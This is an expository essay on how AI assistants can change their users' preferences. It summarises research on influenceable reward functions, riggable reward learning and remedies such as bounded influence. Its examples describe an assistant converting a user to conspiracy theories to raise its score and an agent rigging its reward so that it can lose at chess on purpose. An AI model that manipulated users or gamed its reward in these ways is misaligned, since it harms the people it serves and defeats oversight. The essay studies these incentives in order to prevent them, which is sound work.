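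The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, proposes building machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. The machines start out uncertain about what people prefer and learn it from their behaviour. If a user reaches for the off switch, she is probably unhappy with what the machine is doing, so a machine that is unsure of her preferences has no incentive to stop her. But a machine that aims to satisfy her future preferences can succeed either by giving her what she will want or by making her want what is easy to give. Changing her preferences also makes the switch less useful, because someone who has come to like whatever the machine does won't reach for it. Russell lists the incentive to change preferences among the unsolved problems of his approach.

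Much research on aligning AI with human values ignores the possibility that an assistant can change its user's preferences. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers, chosen from those that cited four influential works between 2016 and 2024. Most of the papers did not define values and relied on preferences instead. Smart and colleagues add that the usual ways of training language models on preferences treat those preferences as fixed.

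### Reward functions that can change

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) presents a model in which a user's preferences can change. It extends the standard Markov decision process. In the standard version, the world is in some state at each step, the machine acts, and the world moves to a new state. A fixed reward function scores each step. The machine looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward over a given number of steps, called the horizon.

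Carroll and colleagues add the user's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything about her that affects how she rates the machine's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. The machine's action can now change the user as well as the world:

P(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

This is the probability that the world moves from s to s′ and the user from θ to θ′ when the machine takes action a. The score for the step is R_θ(s, a, s′), which depends on which θ is used to judge it. In the formula for value learning, the weights w that described a person stayed fixed. Here θ plays a similar role, but it can change, and the machine can cause that change.

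The user may score the same action differently now than she would after her preferences change. Sometimes one policy is best under every reward function she could come to have, and then the assistant should follow it. Otherwise the designer has to decide which of her reward functions count, since that choice doesn't follow from the mathematics.

### Bob and the conspiracy feed

Bob has an assistant that can show him conspiracy theories or do nothing. Seeing the content turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he recovers as soon as the assistant stops showing it. The two Bobs score the assistant's actions very differently:

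| | Show the content | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is | −100 | 10 |
| Bob once converted | 100 | −100 |

Suppose the assistant maximises real-time reward, in which each step gets the score that Bob would give it at that moment. The first showing costs 100 points, but by the next step Bob is a convert and every further showing earns 100. Over H steps the totals are:

always show the content: −100 + 100 × (H − 1)
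always do nothing: 10 × H

Over two steps, converting Bob earns 0 points and leaving him alone earns 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and over ten they are 800 and 100. The assistant therefore converts Bob whenever the horizon is longer than two steps.

The original Bob's objection counts, but only once. If he scored the first showing at −10,000 instead of −100, converting him would still give the assistant a higher total score after 113 steps. He could make his objection larger for longer horizons, but the converted Bob could also raise his approval, and neither would have a reason to stop.

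Bob's ending up with 800 points instead of 100 would show that he is better off only if a point meant the same to both Bobs and measured how well his life is going. Carroll and colleagues think of the scores as what software would learn from a person's feedback, which reflects biases and passing moods as well as preferences. The converted Bob's 100 points show that he approves of the content, but he approves because he has been reading it, so his approval is weak evidence that it does him any good.

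If the assistant instead uses Bob's initial preferences throughout, it leaves him alone. By those preferences, doing nothing for ten steps scores 100 points, while constant conspiracy theories score −1,000. But if Bob already believed in conspiracies when the assistant learned his preferences, the same rule makes it keep him that way. If he lost interest for some other reason, the assistant would draw him back in. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again every few months might not help, because by then he would repeat that he wants the content.

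Using Bob's final preferences is worse, because the assistant can then score higher by changing him even in a single step. After being shown the content, he rates showing it at 100 points, whereas if the assistant does nothing, he rates doing nothing at 10. Carroll and colleagues compare this to training chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers, where the chatbot can win people over before they give their ratings.

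They also propose a much more cautious rule, under which every self Bob could become must score the assistant's policy at least as highly as doing nothing. The original Bob loses 110 points each time the content appears, so the assistant never shows it. If several policies pass, the rule selects one that cannot be improved for one self without making it worse for another. Dixit and Norman looked for similar agreement when they judged advertising by people's tastes before and after it.

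This rule protects Bob, but it always permits doing nothing, even though the converted Bob scores that at −100. Kanwal and Tran object that in many real situations it would permit little else. For example, a pupil might later come to hate mathematics, and that possible future self's objections could rule out every lesson.

### Eight ways to decide whose scores count

Carroll and colleagues compare these four objectives with four others:

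| Objective | Whose scores the assistant maximises | Motive | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user's at each moment | The person living through a moment should judge it | Converts Bob if the horizon exceeds two steps |
| Final reward | The user's at the end, applied to every step | People judge better in hindsight | Converts Bob even in one step |
| Initial reward | The user's at the start, applied to every step | Changing the user should not raise the score | Locks in early preferences, and can still change the user |
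| Natural shifts reward | Those the user would have given at each moment without the assistant | Leaves room for ordinary growth | Gives no credit for helping the user improve beyond that, and can still change her |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user's at each moment, using only policies that leave her development as it would have been | Rules out influence directly | Often leaves nothing to do, and forbids welcome changes |
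| Myopic reward | The user's for the next step only | A machine that ignores the future cannot plan to change anyone | Encourages clickbait, and makes the assistant less capable |
| Privileged reward | One chosen self's, applied to every step | Some selves are better judges | Someone must choose the self |
| Agreement of all selves (ParetoUD) | None alone: every possible self must do at least as well as under inaction | No self loses by having the assistant | Often permits only inaction |

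Carroll and colleagues tried all eight on a few small examples and judged the results, while warning that readers might judge them differently. Only constrained real-time reward and the agreement of all selves never led to behaviour they judged clearly undesirable. In Bob's case and the three others discussed below, both avoided it by leaving things as they would have been without the assistant's influence.

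### The unhappy poet and the disappointed reader

Judging an assistant by its user's initial preferences can fail, even though it seems safe because the assistant gains nothing by changing those preferences. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he isn't doing anything about it. His assistant can encourage him. If he becomes a poet, he will come to dislike the life and score it at −10 per step.

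An assistant that serves Derek's initial preferences gets him writing and keeps him at it, even though this turns him into someone who doesn't want to write. It would do the same if the −10 were −10,000, because its total doesn't include the later Derek's scores.

Derek accepted in advance that he might be unhappy, which weakens the case against the assistant. Many people knowingly choose hard lives and would resent an assistant that talked them out of it. But Derek accepted unhappiness for the sake of an ambition that the later Derek no longer has. He passes the earlier-self test, which is a reason to help him begin but a poor reason to keep pushing him for years after he has changed his mind.

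Judging outcomes by Derek's final preferences leads to even odder behaviour. The best policy is to encourage Derek until the last step and then stop, so that he has his ambition back when he gives his verdict and judges the years of poetry favourably.

Making an assistant consider only the next step keeps it from planning to change people, but it can still change them for the worse. Clickbait is the standard example. Suppose a reader who trusts a news site gives an ordinary story 5 points and a clickbait story 8. The clickbait disappoints her, and she gives every later story there 1 point. A system that counts only the next story's score chooses clickbait. Over ten stories, ordinary news would earn 50 points and clickbait 17 (8 + 9 × 1), so a system with a longer horizon would mostly avoid clickbait. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason.

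Clickbait also changes the user, but the change eventually lowers the machine's score, so a longer planning horizon discourages it. The same longer horizon encourages converting Bob, because that raises the score later. No single horizon length is therefore safe against both kinds of harmful influence.

### Why a long horizon favours changing the user

Carroll and colleagues prove a general result about real-time reward, assuming that the user has only two possible reward functions, that each action has a predictable result, and that once she changes she cannot change back. If the machine can earn a higher average score per step after changing her than it ever could without changing her, then every policy that maximises real-time reward over a long enough horizon will change her.

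This is because the loss from changing her is limited, whereas the gain recurs at every step. Bob does not quite fit the theorem, since he recovers when the assistant stops, but the same reasoning applies to him. Converting him earns 90 × H − 200 points more than leaving him alone. The 200 is fixed, while 90 × H grows the longer the assistant runs, so converting him eventually earns more.

The theorem describes the best possible policy but does not show that a particular machine will find it. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, an ordinary learning algorithm did learn to change its users, though the researchers had designed those users to be susceptible. The theorem also depends on the changed user being easier to satisfy. If people are already as easy to please as they can become, the incentive to change them disappears, but a designer would have trouble knowing that in advance. The practical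 danger is greatest for an assistant that someone keeps for decades, because even a slow change with initial losses then has time to produce a net gain.

### Bob's numbers in a different story

Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the sofa. Her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 points and being left alone at 10. Exercise energises her, and she then rates a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100.

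These numbers are the same as Bob's, so any rule based only on them that nudges Diana must also convert Bob. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the feed to leave Bob alone. If they are right, no such rule can give the correct answer in both cases. Carroll and colleagues add that even the nudge is debatable, because Diana may have good reason to want a rest.

The same table describes a teacher who assigns *Emma* to a bored class. The pupils dislike the book at first, but some come to love it and are glad the teacher insisted. If a machine records only how people rate each step before and after they change, its records of harmful influence and good teaching can be identical.

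An obvious objection is that the model leaves out important differences between the two cases. Diana can feel for herself whether exercise gives her energy, so her new preference does fairly well on the reasons test. Bob's feed might have persuaded him just as well if every story in it had been invented. Diana may also have set up the trainer in January because she expected to resist it in February. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description could separate the two cases, but doubt that designers could gather all the relevant information for an assistant that deals with every part of someone's life. Their model also doesn't let people directly score the change from one self to another, which is what Bob and Diana would most want to tell a designer about.

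### Learning that a machine cannot rig

So far the assistant has known how each version of its user would score everything. A real assistant has to learn what she wants while it acts, and its actions can affect what it learns. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who decides on a career by asking one parent. If the parent says "banker", the child will get 10 points for becoming a banker, which is easy. If the parent says "doctor", the child will get 1 point for becoming a doctor, which is harder.

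Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". The child can then get the 10 points by asking the mother, and learns nothing by asking. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process riggable. It is unriggable if the machine's actions make no difference to the reward function it can expect to end up with:

expected reward function under one policy = expected reward function under any other policy

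They also define a stricter condition. A process is uninfluenceable if the right reward function depends only on facts about the world that the machine's actions do not affect. This holds if the parents always agree, because asking either one then reveals what both think.

A process can be unriggable without meeting the other condition. If each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently of the other parent, the child has an even chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent it asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of which parent to ask still decides the career.

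A machine about to play chess shows how much that gap can matter. A coin toss decides its colour, and it normally gets a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it gets the point if its opponent wins. Either way, it has an even chance of being rewarded for a white victory, so the process is unriggable. Yet the machine will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues prove that the two conditions are equivalent on average if the range of possible worlds is wide enough, but a designer who wants to rule out cases like this should aim for the stricter one.

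An assistant that learns Bob's taste from his ratings while choosing what he reads is riggable, because changing his taste would change the ratings it can expect. Armstrong and colleagues describe a remedy that scores the assistant by the reward function it would have learned under some default policy, so it would gain nothing by persuading Bob.

This protects the assistant's learning better than it protects the user. If Derek's assistant learned his ambition before it started encouraging him, it cannot rig what it learns, but it still makes him miserable. The stricter condition also assumes that there is a fact to learn about what the user wants. If people partly construct their preferences when someone asks, as the experiments with prices suggest, there may be no such fact before the question.

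### Asking people how they want to change

Bob could say that he doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist, however much he would enjoy it afterwards, and Diana could say that she wants her trainer to push her. Their answers would let us tell the two cases apart, which we can't do from the numbers alone. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) argues that any ethics of preference change needs meta-preferences of this kind. It also argues that designers should ask how people want their preferences to form, since someone may be happy to become a vegetarian after reading about farming but not after subliminal advertising.

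The essay *Are Humans 'Human Compatible'?* reports that Russell doubts that someone who prefers A to B would ever choose to prefer B instead. Clara made that choice when she taught herself to enjoy cold water.

But an assistant that can change what people want can also change what they want to want, as Holton's hypnotist did. A designer could guard against this by recording people's meta-preferences before the assistant has had much influence and treating later changes with suspicion, but that brings back lock-in. In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Months later she asks for fast food and tells it to forget the earlier instruction. She may have reconsidered, or the assistant may have soothed her worries because that made her easier to satisfy.

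Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary one, so the assistant cannot simply hold Alice to her first instruction. She could, however, decide at the start how she may cancel it, for instance by repeating the request to cancel a week later or by talking it over with a friend. Her first instruction would then keep some authority, but she could still overrule it in a way the assistant does not control. It would be unwise to rely on this method for someone whose friends all use the same assistant.

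### Limits on how far an assistant may move someone

Kanwal and Tran would cap the amount of influence instead of sorting it into good and bad. They compare what a person would want after using the assistant with what she would want under a baseline policy:

gap at time t = distance between her expected preferences with the assistant and under the baseline

The gaps over the whole period must total no more than a fixed budget, and no single gap may exceed a fixed maximum. Suppose Bob's interest in conspiracy theories would stay at 10 on a scale of 100 without the assistant, but rises to 12, 14 and 16 over three weeks with it. The gaps are 2, 4 and 6, which use 12 points of the budget.

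Because the gaps add up, a lasting change keeps counting against the budget after the person has stopped changing. That makes sense for Bob, but a pupil who learns to love mathematics and goes on loving it would eventually exceed any budget. Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to slow change down, but their formula restricts the size of the gap, so an assistant could make the whole permitted change in one day. Limiting how much the gap grows from one step to the next would fix this.

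A more basic difficulty is that the limits treat a drinker who gives up alcohol the same as a teenager who starts drinking. Kanwal and Tran concede that comparing people with how they would be without intervention is inadequate when their existing preferences involve addiction or discrimination. They allow other baselines, such as a human tutor, so that an assistant could change a pupil about as much as a good teacher would. They leave open the choice of baseline and limits. Even so, a rough cap has one advantage over the other proposals, which is that it restrains influence nobody has yet recognised as harmful.

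### A baseline when the assistant is everywhere

Bounded influence, natural shifts and the agreement of all selves each depend on knowing what would happen without the assistant's influence. Researchers can estimate this for one new app by giving it to some people and not to others. This gets much harder once assistants help people choose their news, friends and jobs from childhood onwards. Switching off Bob's assistant for a month would mainly show how he copes with losing it, and he would still hear from his friends what their own assistants had told them.

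Researchers could compare whole towns with and without assistants, as the study of women leaders in West Bengal compared villages. That would capture the influence of friends, but only while comparable towns without assistants still exist. After that, researchers could only compare assistants with each other. They might find that one assistant makes people more interested in conspiracy theories than another does, but they wouldn't learn what people would have wanted without either.

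Carroll and colleagues argue that where inaction is especially hard to define, designers should be even more careful about influence rather than drop the idea of "no influence". People can also choose a baseline, such as an assistant that answers questions but never makes unrequested suggestions. Comparing against this assistant would show how much the suggestions change people. It would not show that the plainer assistant leaves them as they would naturally have been, and people would have to argue about whether that assistant's influence is acceptable.

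### What people would want if they knew more

In 2004, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that AI should aim at what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more like the people they wished to be. He called this coherent extrapolated volition and applied it to humanity as a whole, but it can also apply to one person. An assistant following it would not be misled by the converted Bob's approval if a better-informed Bob would reject the conspiracy theories.

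Nobody can ask the better-informed Bob what he wants, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could reach such a state. An assistant that guessed wrong could excuse almost any influence by claiming that a wiser Bob would thank it. There may also be several possible wiser Bobs, with different preferences. Franklin and colleagues point out that the usual standard of full information and calm reflection is itself a meta-preference, since some people believe their truest wants emerge in moments of strong feeling. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, add that some changes in values have nothing to do with information. A woman who takes up a new way of life may be no better informed than before, so asking what she would want with more facts does not settle whether to serve her old preferences or her new ones.

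Defenders of the idea can adopt a more limited version. An assistant can tell Bob that a story is false even if Bob is not wise. Kanwal and Tran propose that an assistant must at least not increase, on average, the factual errors on which people's preferences depend. This would rule out converting Bob with invented stories while leaving Derek free to decide about poetry. It would not have protected Omar, whose taste changed without his believing anything false.

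Another option is to measure how people's lives go. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, would judge AI by whether it adds to people's lasting ability to flourish. This works well for Alice's diet, since her doctor can check her health. It gives little guidance on whether Omar should listen to jazz, and people disagree about what besides health counts as flourishing.

### The standards of a good assistant

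Tan and colleagues argue that designers should make an AI system meet the standards of its role, as people expect of a librarian or a nurse, rather than treat anyone's preferences as the final target. A general assistant would use its user's preferences as information while following rules about how to help. It would admit when it is unsure what she wants, and help her understand a hard choice without pretending to know the answer. It would let her values change through reflection and exploration without manipulating them.

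This explains why Bob and Diana seem different, since a trainer's job includes pushing a reluctant client but a librarian's doesn't include making a reader more gullible. Tan and colleagues also observe that developers already do something like this. The people who rate chatbots' answers during training often judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, rather than saying what they would like for themselves.

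A critic can answer that an assistant told not to manipulate people still needs to know what counts as manipulation, and philosophers have not agreed on a definition. The standards attached to a role can also be bad. Jayamma's employer, for example, may have behaved just as people expected of a kiln owner. Tan and colleagues accept that society has to decide what the standards are, and want everyone affected to take part in negotiating them.

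Teachers and doctors also work under unfinished standards, and they mostly help people in ways that others find acceptable. Their professions settle many cases one at a time, without a general theory of which self to serve. An assistant could follow similar rules, such as never hiding the purpose of a recommendation, even while people argue about harder cases like Derek's. Winning over one user would not let it loosen those rules, as it could if its target were her approval. An assistant that millions of people consult every day might still shift public opinion about what assistants should do, so people revising the rules would need evidence besides user satisfaction.
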